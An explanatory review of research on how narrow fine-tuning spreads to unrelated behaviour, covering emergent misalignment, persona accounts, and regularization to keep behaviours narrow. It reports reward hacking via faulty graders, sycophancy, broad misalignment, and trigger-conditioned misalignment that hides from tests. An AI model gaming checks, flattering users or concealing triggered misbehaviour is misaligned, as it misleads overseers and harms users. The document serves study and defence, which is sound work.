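- The edit is small. How small depends partly on the overlap, so when the overlap is slight the theorem covers only very slight edits.

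The proof builds on work on "lazy" training, in which a model with far more parameters than examples fits the examples after its parameters move only a short distance, so the model behaves almost like a linear one. Theorists have mostly used this to show that training succeeds, but Awasthi and colleagues use it to show that training must also affect unrelated outputs.

The proof starts from the minimum distance the parameters have to move. One unit of movement changes the fine-tuning outputs by at most about σ, so removing an error of ‖r₀‖ takes a movement of at least roughly ‖r₀‖/σ. Each step of gradient descent combines the gradients of the fine-tuning examples, and those gradients barely change over a short distance, so nearly all of the movement stays inside the original tangent space. By the definition of overlap, each unit of movement then changes the evaluation outputs by at least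 γ in root-mean-square terms. The total change in those outputs is therefore at least roughly γ‖r₀‖/σ, and squaring this gives the bound, up to the constant.

The approximation introduces two errors, one because the model isn't quite linear and the other because the movement strays slightly outside the tangent space. Both errors shrink with the square of the edit's size, while the main effect shrinks in proportion to the size. An edit ten times smaller has an effect ten times smaller and errors about a hundred times smaller, so for a small enough edit, the errors can't cancel the effect.

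### Varying the overlap

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a small two-layer neural network, and a model with one attention layer (the component that lets a language model relate different parts of its input) followed by a small network. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, and each token was a list of 80 numbers rather than text.

The researchers created two populations of inputs, A and B, and trained each model on 5,000 examples drawn equally from both. They then fine-tuned each model on 8 to 100 examples from A, with the desired outputs shifted according to a fixed rule. They measured how much the model's outputs changed on 1,000 new inputs from B and averaged the results over 40 trials.

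To vary the overlap, they generated the tokens of each population from six directions in the 80-dimensional space, plus a little noise. The two populations shared anywhere from none to all six of these directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover rose as follows:

| Model | No shared directions | All six shared | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 | About 60 times |
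| Attention | 0.0062 | 0.1493 | About 24 times |

The researchers also calculated the tangent-space overlap from the models' gradients, and it rose with the number of shared directions. This matters because the theorem is about gradients, and inputs that share directions don't necessarily have similar gradients in a nonlinear model. But the calculated overlap was often tiny and noisy because it depends on the single least sensitive direction.

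### Why distance and movement are poor guides

*The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) calls a neural network locally elastic if training on one input has a large effect on its predictions for similar inputs and a small effect on its predictions for dissimilar ones. For example, training a locally elastic network on a picture of a German shepherd should have little effect on how it classifies a trailer truck. The paper finds this pattern in nonlinear networks but not in linear classifiers, where an update can greatly change the prediction for a dissimilar input.

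Awasthi and colleagues tested the effect of distance by keeping the average of both populations at zero and spreading B's inputs further and further out. Inputs from B were then further from the fine-tuning examples on average, yet spillover increased. The two-weight model behaves the same way. If the medical question had features of (4, 0) instead of (2, 0), it would be further from the legal question, but its score would rise by 1.6 instead of 0.8.

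This refutes the idea that distance protects an input, but it doesn't separate distance from overlap, because spreading out B's inputs also makes the outputs more sensitive to the weights. In the linear model, the squared overlap is proportional to the variance of B's inputs, so both explanations predict more spillover. The experiment with shared directions is better evidence because the average squared distance between an input from A and one from B is the same however many directions they share, and spillover still rose by a factor of 24 or more.

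The distance between a prompt's activations and those of the training data can help predict how fine-tuning will change the model's answer. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on insecure code or harmful advice, then rated how "evil" their answers were to 822 other prompts. Prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data drew more evil answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation was calculated on averages of up to 20 prompts, so it would probably be weaker for individual prompts. For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which could explain part of the pattern.

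Li and colleagues' result is compatible with the theorem. For the weights in a model's last layer, the gradient of an output is the list of activations that enter the layer, so inputs with similar activations have similar gradients there. Li and colleagues also used activations from other layers, where the connection is less direct. Still, two questions that look different to a reader can produce similar activations in a model.

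Parameter movement is also a poor guide to spillover. Awasthi and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original parameters, and fine-tuned the attention model on 100 examples. The penalty greatly reduced the movement, but spillover was still large when the overlap was large. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, report results that suggest why. They used a similar penalty while training RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences. A moderate penalty cut the movement from 2.52 to 0.52, while accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.8%. If a model can learn a task just as well with a fifth of the movement, the amount of movement is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed.

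### From small models to language models

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap could explain emergent misalignment, but say confirming this would require a more detailed study of real language models. The setting of their theorem differs from ordinary fine-tuning in several ways.

Adding training examples can weaken the bound, because it enlarges the tangent space, and a single direction that doesn't affect the other output reduces the overlap to zero. Suppose the firm adds another legal question to the two-weight model, with features of (2, 3). The tangent space now includes every direction, including (0, 1), which has no effect on the medical score. The overlap and the bound are therefore zero, whether or not training changes the medical score. If the firm wants the scores of the two legal questions to rise by 1 and 3, training leads to weights of (0, 1), and the medical score doesn't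 change. But if it wants both to rise by 1, training leads to weights of (0.5, 0), and the medical score also rises by 1.

A language model makes this worse because it has so many outputs. Before writing each token, it scores every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each of the firm's 2,000 refusals is 50 tokens long, the fine-tuning set covers 10 billion scores. The theorem assumes far fewer outputs than parameters, and many language models have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

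It is also unclear how often fine-tuning is "lazy" in practice. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). When they presented a task as filling in a missing word, fine-tuning often behaved as the theory predicts, but not always. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that penalizing movement could bring training closer to the linear approximation, though on the sentiment task only fairly strong penalties did so.

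Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also calculated the products of gradients among 32 training examples, and found that the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix was "almost always close to zero". Some combination of the outputs was therefore nearly impossible to change. The edit size that the theorem permits shrinks with the square of this eigenvalue, so when the eigenvalue is near zero, the theorem permits almost no edit. The calculation included only a small set of added parameters, and the eigenvalue might be larger for the full model.

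Developers train language models to predict tokens rather than to minimize squared error, but the basic mechanism still applies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses Ren and Sutherland's formula for how one training step changes a model's probabilities on another prompt, and that formula also contains the product of the two gradients. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this product stays relatively stable throughout training in an example with handwritten digits. But a formula for one step is much weaker than a lower bound on the result of a whole training run.

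Comparing gradients in large models gives more direct evidence. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When one insecure and one secure example were paired at random, the insecure example's gradient was closer to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. These figures show a connection between the code and the harmful answers, but no one could have used them to predict it, because they come from models that were already misaligned. The theorem, by contrast, uses gradients from before fine-tuning.

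*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses a related score that measures how far a fine-tuning update moves a model in the directions that matter most to its safe behaviour. When training updated all the parameters, the score separated datasets that badly damaged safety from those that did less harm. Some datasets that looked harmless scored about as high as openly harmful ones.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions inside a model that seem to carry broad misalignment. Removing these directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but removing them from the weight gradients left the rate at 26.6%. This result is still consistent with the theorem, because the remaining gradients could overlap with the harmful behaviour, but it suggests that blocking a few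 directions in the gradient may not be enough to prevent spillover.

### The amount of change and its direction

Spillover loss measures only how much the outputs change. If the medical score had fallen by 0.8 instead of rising, the loss would still be 0.32. The loss can also be the same whether a reply becomes slightly more polite or slightly more dangerous.

The theorem also applies to inputs that the developer wants to change. In Awasthi and colleagues' experiments, the rule for shifting the outputs of A could apply just as easily to B. A developer who wanted the rule to hold everywhere would consider some of the spillover successful generalization. The firm likewise wants its two thousand examples to affect answers to questions on maritime salvage, so the gradients of the examples and those questions need to overlap somewhat.

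Suppose a salvage question has a legal feature of only 0.5 in the two-weight model because it contains little legal vocabulary. Gradient descent on the original legal question raises the salvage question's score to 0.9, while the solution that leaves medical scores unchanged raises it to 0.5. If the assistant refuses whenever the score is above 0.7, it refuses both the salvage question and the medical one after gradient descent, but answers both under the other solution.

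## How behaviour learned in one context spreads to others

In the model with two weights, most of the spillover came from a feature that every question shared. Real conversations with a chat model also share a prefix and an assistant header, the short marker after the user's message that opens the model's turn. Both can be identical whether the user asks about a lease or a rash. If training ties a behaviour to this shared text, the behaviour can appear in conversations that have nothing else in common with the training data.

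### Behaviour attached to the template

*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), by Jiachen Zhao, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, proposes an explanation for emergent misalignment. The queries in a training set vary, but the template tokens before them stay the same. The model can therefore learn to associate part of the trained behaviour with those tokens, which also precede every unrelated query. If this is right, replacing the template tokens should restore much of the model's good behaviour, and changing the query should do much less. The researchers report that pattern in a small Qwen model. Their remedy, Token-Regularized Finetuning, targets the template tokens during training.

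The firm's model could likewise learn to refuse in response to a shared prefix, because it can probably detect a fixed string of tokens more easily than a legal question.

Independent evidence indicates that features common to all the training examples affect how a model processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the originals. They ran both versions on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training topic and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks instead. Using results like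 these and five test prompts, a language-model agent worked out the broad aim of the training for 30 of the 33 models.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its error by always favouring baking. They tested this on three small models by removing such a bias from the activations. All three then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of them predicted unrelated text better. This supports the general idea behind the piggyback hypothesis, but it doesn't show that template tokens in particular carry the behaviour, because the web texts weren't conversations.

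### One persona beneath the others

OpenAI's goblin behaviour spread differently, from conversations with one system prompt to conversations without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to explain why some behaviours spread this way and others appear only with the system prompt used in training.

Some explanations of how behaviour spreads between contexts start from the default persona, the character a chat model shows when no instruction asks for another. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) connects this character to a direction in the model's activations and reports that some prompts and conversations can push a model away from it.

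Zhao and colleagues also propose a hierarchy in which the default persona is shared, so it still influences the model when a system prompt asks for a different, "local" persona. In their account, behaviour spreads when it is trained in a context close to the default, because that training changes the shared persona. Training in a distant context mostly changes the local persona, so the behaviour stays in that context.

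One experiment, meant to show that defaults persist under contrary instructions, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt. The fine-tuned model accepted all of them. Under a system prompt telling it to refuse anything harmful, it still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. The original model's caution also persisted, as a prompt telling it to accept everything raised its acceptance rate only to 76.1%. These results make a shared default plausible, but they do little to favour it over the piggyback hypothesis, because some template tokens stay the same when the system prompt changes.

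### Measuring how far a behaviour spreads

Zhao and colleagues measure spread by testing a fine-tuned model on similar queries under many prefixes. Let B(s) be how often it shows the trained behaviour under prefix *s*. Then

narrowness = B(training prefix) − average of B over the other prefixes

The average leaves out prefixes that explicitly ask for the behaviour. Suppose the firm trains its refusals with the prefix "You are a helpful assistant" and tests them under three other conditions. The table gives invented rates of refusing legal questions for three possible models.

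| Model | Training prompt | Tutor prompt | Travel-agent prompt | No system prompt | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| B | 90% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 85 points |
| C | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0 points |

Model A's refusals have spread to other prompts, while Model B's still occur mostly under the training prompt. Model C has the lowest narrowness because it has barely learned to refuse. A low value therefore indicates spread only if the behaviour is common under the training prompt.

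Narrowness is also only one part of specificity. A model that refuses legal questions only under the training prompt could still refuse medical questions there. High narrowness isn't always good, either. If the regulator's ban applies to the whole product, Model B gives illegal advice under any other system prompt.

### The 120 fine-tuned models

The researchers tested their prediction on two fairly small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained four behaviours under 15 system prompts each, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were:

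- mentioning goblins;
- keeping the reasoning short on mathematics problems;
- praising and confirming a user's answer about a greatest common divisor;
- writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

The third is a clear case of proxy overlap. The user's answer was always correct in training, so the examples were consistent with both honest confirmation and flattery. Only the test used wrong answers. The system prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to instructions to play an angel, a merchant or an amnesiac, and one was gibberish.

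Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default. They combined each prompt with 10,000 web texts, recorded the activations at the last token before the reply, and averaged them into a "persona vector". The distance between two prompts is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, averaged over several middle layers, so it is zero when the vectors point the same way.

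Behaviour trained under more distant prompts spread less. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 across the four behaviours for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract describes the first figure as a correlation with similarity, but its methods and results use distance.) These correlations correspond to roughly half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. The average rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 for Qwen and 0.47 for Llama.

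Because the distance is known before training, a developer could compare several candidate prompts and choose a distant one to keep a behaviour contained. But with 15 prompts, a correlation of 0.59 for a single behaviour would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.85. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the relationship varies between behaviours, and recommend using distance only to rank prompts, since it can't predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

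The correlation also doesn't show that personas are the cause. Prompts far from the default probably differ from it in other ways, such as having unusual wording. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training under a fixed, arbitrary prompt can be enough to stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. They call this effect conditionalization, and found that rephrasing the prompt during training reduced it. A model might learn that an unusual string signals the behaviour, without adopting any character.

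A prompt's content can also affect how far trained behaviour spreads. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors, then tested whether they would also reveal hidden objectives. Training under a system prompt with instructions to admit errors reduced the spread to hidden objectives, while training under one that described a persona of "uncompromising honesty" increased what the models revealed in two of four tasks. If the prompt already includes instructions for the exact behaviour, training may need to change the model itself less. A few of the 15 prompts in the persona study also included instructions for one of the trained behaviours, so distance may not be the only reason behaviour trained under them stayed narrow.

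### Which tokens the behaviour depends on

Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to look for the source of the behaviour inside the model. They ran a fine-tuned model on a query but, at one layer, replaced its activations at certain tokens with the original model's activations on the same input. If this made the behaviour less common, the fine-tuned activations at those tokens must have contributed to it. They patched either the prefix, which included the marker that opens the user's turn, or the assistant header.

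Patching the prefix greatly reduced goblins in models where the behaviour was narrow, while patching the header had little effect. The opposite was true of the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", whose goblins spread widely. For reward hacking, the header mattered more in most models, but the prefix mattered more as the behaviour became narrower. In the helpful-assistant model, patching the header at layer 16 reduced reward hacking from 72% to 46%, a large effect for a few tokens at one layer, although most of the behaviour remained.

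The piggyback hypothesis emphasises the tokens before the query, whereas these results link the widest spread to the header after it. This is only partly a disagreement, because the two accounts mostly explain different things. The first concerns why a behaviour reaches new queries when the template stays the same, and the second why it reaches new system prompts when the kind of query stays the same. On both accounts, a behaviour should spread through whatever the training context shares with the new one. The prefix in the patching experiment also contained both a system prompt, which varied between models, and a marker for the user's turn, which did not. Patching the two separately would show which of them the narrow behaviours depend on.

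Patching is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, but the researchers patched each model under its own training prompt. The results show what the behaviour depends on under that prompt, but they don't directly show what makes it spread to other prompts, or that the header holds a persona. By the middle layers, the header tokens already contain information from the prefix and the query, so patching them removes any fine-tuned information they contain, whatever its source.

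### Moving a prompt closer to the default

If distance from the default keeps a behaviour narrow, reducing that distance before training should make the behaviour spread further. Zhao and colleagues first tested this by training models in two stages. Stage 1 taught a behaviour with no system prompt, and Stage 2 taught the same or another behaviour under a different prompt. Stage 1 made the Stage 2 behaviour less narrow in every pairing. When both stages taught the goblin behaviour, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

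Some of that fall is automatic, because after Stage 1 the model already mentioned goblins in 46.4% of its replies under the other prompts. But Stage 2 then raised the rate to 68.0%, whereas Stage 2 alone left it at 0.4%, so the first round of training evidently made the second spread much further. The evidence from reward hacking is weaker, because its rate under other prompts rose only from 64.5% after Stage 1 to 71.0% after both stages.

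The pairings of different behaviours avoid most of this problem. After Stage 1 training on goblins, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4. The goblin training had also moved the Stage 2 prompts closer to the default. A developer could easily do something similar by accident, since companies often train chat models in several stages and then fine-tune them for particular uses.

In a more direct experiment, Stage 1 taught no target behaviour. The researchers trained the model to reply to 8,000 web texts under one prompt as it would under another. In the table, "playful mentor" is a short prompt similar to OpenAI's Nerdy one, and distance is measured from the default. The last three columns show narrowness, in points, after Stage 2.

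| Stage 1 training | Distance | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor imitates the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful mentor imitates an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful mentor imitates a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

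Imitating the default reduced narrowness the most for all three behaviours, as the account predicts. Results for the other two prompts the researchers tried went in the same direction, so this is the best evidence that distance has some causal effect.

The sizes of the effects fit less well. Imitating the default removed about 94% of the distance, but goblins remained almost as narrow as before. The control in the last row, which involves neither the playful mentor nor the default, hardly changed the distance, yet the narrowness of sycophancy still fell by 9 points. Some of the fall in the other rows may therefore come from extra training of any kind. Imitation also makes the model's replies under the two prompts more alike in every respect, including style and length, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the persona.

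### Persona-preserving regularization

The account suggests a remedy, which is to hold the default persona in place while training under another prompt. Zhao and colleagues call this persona-preserving regularization. Let f₀ be the model before training and f the model during it. For supervised fine-tuning they minimize

L = L_task + average over x of D_KL( f₀(· | default, x) ‖ f(· | default, x) )

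L_task is the ordinary training loss under the training prefix. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The second term therefore penalizes the model for changing its replies under the default prefix. This is similar to requiring the medical score to stay at zero in the two-weight model, but the protected inputs here differ in prefix instead of topic.

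A difficult test for the penalty was training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", where behaviour normally spreads widely. Without the penalty, Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its replies under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%. The penalty also reduced reward hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7% in Qwen and from 87.1% to 24.5% in Llama, with little or no loss under the training prompt. Training on samples of the original model's default replies worked about as well as the penalty.

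The penalty applied only to the default prefix, but most of the test prompts differed from it. Protecting the default therefore also protected other contexts, which supports the idea that they share something with it. But the protection was incomplete. A Llama model that games a quarter of its coding tests under prompts it wasn't trained on would still be a serious problem.

In the reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers aimed to prevent reward hacking altogether. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a faulty grader that accepted the model's own definition of the test function as long as it ran without an error, so an empty test received the same reward as a correct solution. Training used a prompt describing an expert Python programmer, and the penalty again applied under the default prefix. This version of the penalty reversed the order of f and f₀ in the divergence,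 which penalizes replies the original model would rarely have written, such as a newly discovered exploit.

The table shows the average accuracy and the range of reward-hacking rates over four test prompts, one of which included an instruction not to hack the reward.

| Method | Average accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42–55% |
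| Standard penalty for moving away from the original model | 40.3% | 0% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

Ordinary training led to hacking in 53.6% of replies even under the prompt that forbade it. Both penalties almost eliminated hacking, so the advantage of preserving the persona is that it retained more accuracy. That advantage is much less certain than the drop in hacking, because the test had only 150 problems, so a gap of 4 points is about six problems, and each method had only three training runs.

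It is also surprising that hacking disappeared under the training prompt, because in supervised fine-tuning the penalty confined a behaviour to that prompt without removing it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the model finds the exploit. Fine-tuning examples demonstrate the behaviour directly, but in reinforcement learning the model has to happen to produce it before the reward can strengthen it. If the penalty makes exploits rarer under every prompt, the model may never try one often enough to learn it. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the method may be less effective when an exploit is easy to find. With a weaker penalty, hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under most prompts but reached 7.6% under one that described the loophole and invited the model to use it.

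### Behaviour that training has confined

A method that confines a behaviour to one context can also hide it from tests run in other contexts. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system prompt, and then asked it general questions. When the trigger was the date 4 July 2031, ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 60.8% of the time with the trigger and 40.3% under other prompts. When training preserved the default persona, the rates were 59.5% and 2.1%. Someone who tested this second model without the date would probably conclude that the training had done little harm.

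The results for different triggers also fit the persona account. With ordinary fine-tuning, narrowness was 8.2 points for a meaningless session number and 11.4 for a random code, but 39.3 for an instruction to be a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy. A session number gives the model no new character to play, so training under it should change the default one. The difference would be hard to explain if any unusual string were enough to confine behaviour.

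Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and fixed system prompts. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to contexts that build up over several turns or come from a document. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) offer some evidence from models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They trained models on harmful examples with a new token as the system prompt, then removed the token before deployment so that users couldn't type it.

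In a control version, Africa and Holmes started the new token as a copy of the word "thing" and gave it no further meaning. Typed text that resembled the token then brought back the harmful behaviour, as the token itself did. The full method first trained the token to represent the harmful trait, and typed prompts then rarely brought the behaviour back on sports and finance. But when the researchers used the models' weights to search for a system prompt, they recovered much of the behaviour in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, though not in Qwen. They conclude that the training hid the behaviour but did not delete it.

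## How narrow examples teach broad traits

In most of the experiments on system prompts, a single behaviour spread from one context to another. Training can also broaden the behaviour itself, so that a model trained on one kind of fault begins to show quite different ones.

### Insecure code and its side effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues described this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

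In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model's answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The second figure is probably the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

Betley and colleagues also trained on nearly the same code but changed the requests, so that the user wanted flawed code for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Hiding a flaw in somebody's program suggests a malicious assistant, while giving a teacher an example of one suggests a helpful assistant. (Inoculation prompts, which ask for the unwanted trait during training, rely on a similar change.)

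This control matters a lot to the theory, so its failure in a smaller model is a little worrying. The persona-subspace paper repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B and found misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. At rates this low, the difference may be an accident of scoring, but the comparison doesn't reproduce the original result.

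Controls that use correct answers have been more reliable. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the insecure-code effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

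In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on four openly available models, using 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each field. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the eight selected questions.

| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
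| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

None of the control models, which were trained on good advice in the same fields, gave misaligned answers more than 0.42% of the time. So neither the subject matter nor further training in itself caused the misalignment.

They also count against a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tuning overwrites a model's safety training and lets earlier behavior return. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, discuss this possibility. But training on good advice should overwrite safety training too. Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before the experiment, it scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow faults. Training on bad advice made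 it broadly misaligned as well. Forgetting safety training may still contribute to misalignment, but it can't explain this result because the model had none to forget.

### Old bird names and chemistry answers

Training examples don't have to be harmful to teach a broad trait. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated bird names, which suggest when a writer lived. According to *Behavioral Couplings*, the model began to behave more broadly as if it belonged to the 19th century.

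Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Wang and colleagues found that a few steps of training on harmless human-written text made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned. These results are harder to interpret than those from the bird names, because good chemistry answers don't suggest any particular bad character, and general damage to the model could explain the results just as well.

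Harmful subject matter isn't sufficient to make a model misaligned either. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misalignment-related features in their models, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Perhaps the training data has to show an assistant giving the bad answers, or text written by a language model has some other property that matters.

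### Why a broad trait might win

The usual explanation for these results has four premises:

1. A narrow rule and a broad trait both fit the training examples.
2. The training loss, which measures the model's prediction error, does not favour the narrow rule.
3. When the loss doesn't settle the matter, training tends to find whichever solution is simpler for the model or already well represented in it.
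4. The broad trait is the simpler or better represented of the two.

If all four are true, we should expect the model to learn the broad trait. People often leave the fourth unstated, but the argument fails without it.

Insecure code fits both "put flaws in programs" and "harm the people you are helping". Outdated bird names fit both "use old names for birds" and "write like someone from the 19th century". When the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes, the code no longer fits "harm the people you are helping" well, because the user wanted the flaws.

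*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers a way to make the rest more exact. It treats learning as compression, so the best solution is the one that minimizes

bits to describe the rule + bits to describe the data, given the rule

Pretraining reduces the number of bits a model needs to describe anything it has already learned about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained model needs 10 bits to describe "act like a malicious assistant", because its training data included many malicious characters, and 15 bits to describe "act like one, but only when writing code". After 6,000 examples of insecure code, both rules predict the data equally well, so the broad rule still needs 5 fewer bits in total, and six million more examples of the same kind wouldn't change this.

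Examples from outside the field would. If each ordinary conversation with a good answer costs the broad rule *g* more bits than the narrow one, the narrow rule becomes cheaper once the number of such conversations exceeds

(L_narrow − L_broad) / g

where L is the number of bits needed to describe each rule. With *g* = 0.1, that takes 50 conversations. The firm's two thousand refusals include no such conversations.

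Correct answers from the same field prevent less misalignment than they might seem to. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when only 25% of the health answers were wrong, while for code it took 75%. Correct and incorrect answers to similar questions don't show the model when to be malicious, so it can fit the data by acting malicious some of the time.

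The weakness of this account is that nobody can look up how many bits a language model needs to encode a trait. If we call a trait simple only because the model learned it, its simplicity can't explain why the model learned it. The argument needs evidence that the broad trait was simple for the model before training began, and that a narrow alternative was available.

### Was a narrow solution available?

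Even if a narrow solution would fit the training replies equally well, ordinary training might not be able to find it.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to push the model towards different solutions. They then looked for a run that was better aligned than another despite having a lower training loss. The differences they found shrank as they tested more answers, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the loss fell, so stopping training early to limit misalignment would also mean learning less of the target.

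That search covered only one model and one dataset. Mukherjee and colleagues trained just three consecutive layers of a model at a time. Models whose last three layers were trained on unsafe medical or sports advice could still learn to give unsafe advice in that field, but they gave less of it in other fields than models whose first three layers were trained. The rate of unsafe advice in the other field rose more slowly with the rate in the trained field for the last layers than for the first in all ten pairs of fields, and in 48 of 50 comparisons of individual models. So narrower solutions exist for unsafe advice, and training every layer tends to miss them. The researchers matched models by how often they gave unsafe advice, which isn't quite the same as matching their loss. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

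Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned insecure-code model on about 120 examples of either secure code or correct health advice. Misalignment fell to 0.1% with the secure code and 0.5% with the health advice. But by the end of a longer run, the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on correct examples from another domain can evidently remove nearly all of a model's broad misalignment but leave more of the original fault than retraining in the same domain.

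Models can also learn from the examples when to show a trait. According to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), training a model to write insecure code after a trigger made it misaligned only when the trigger was present. The model had learned when to be malicious, but its misalignment still extended to many subjects besides code.

### Characters the model already knows

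To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they hypothesized that the important features form during pretraining. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, then tested which of them controlled misalignment.

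The most effective feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made those models less misaligned. Several other effective features concerned sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

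This suggests that training strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes the bad answers in the training set more probable and so lowers the loss. Strengthening the character would also bring out its other traits, such as its opinions about dictators. The same thing happened in reinforcement learning, where the models had no examples to copy. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, some of the models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

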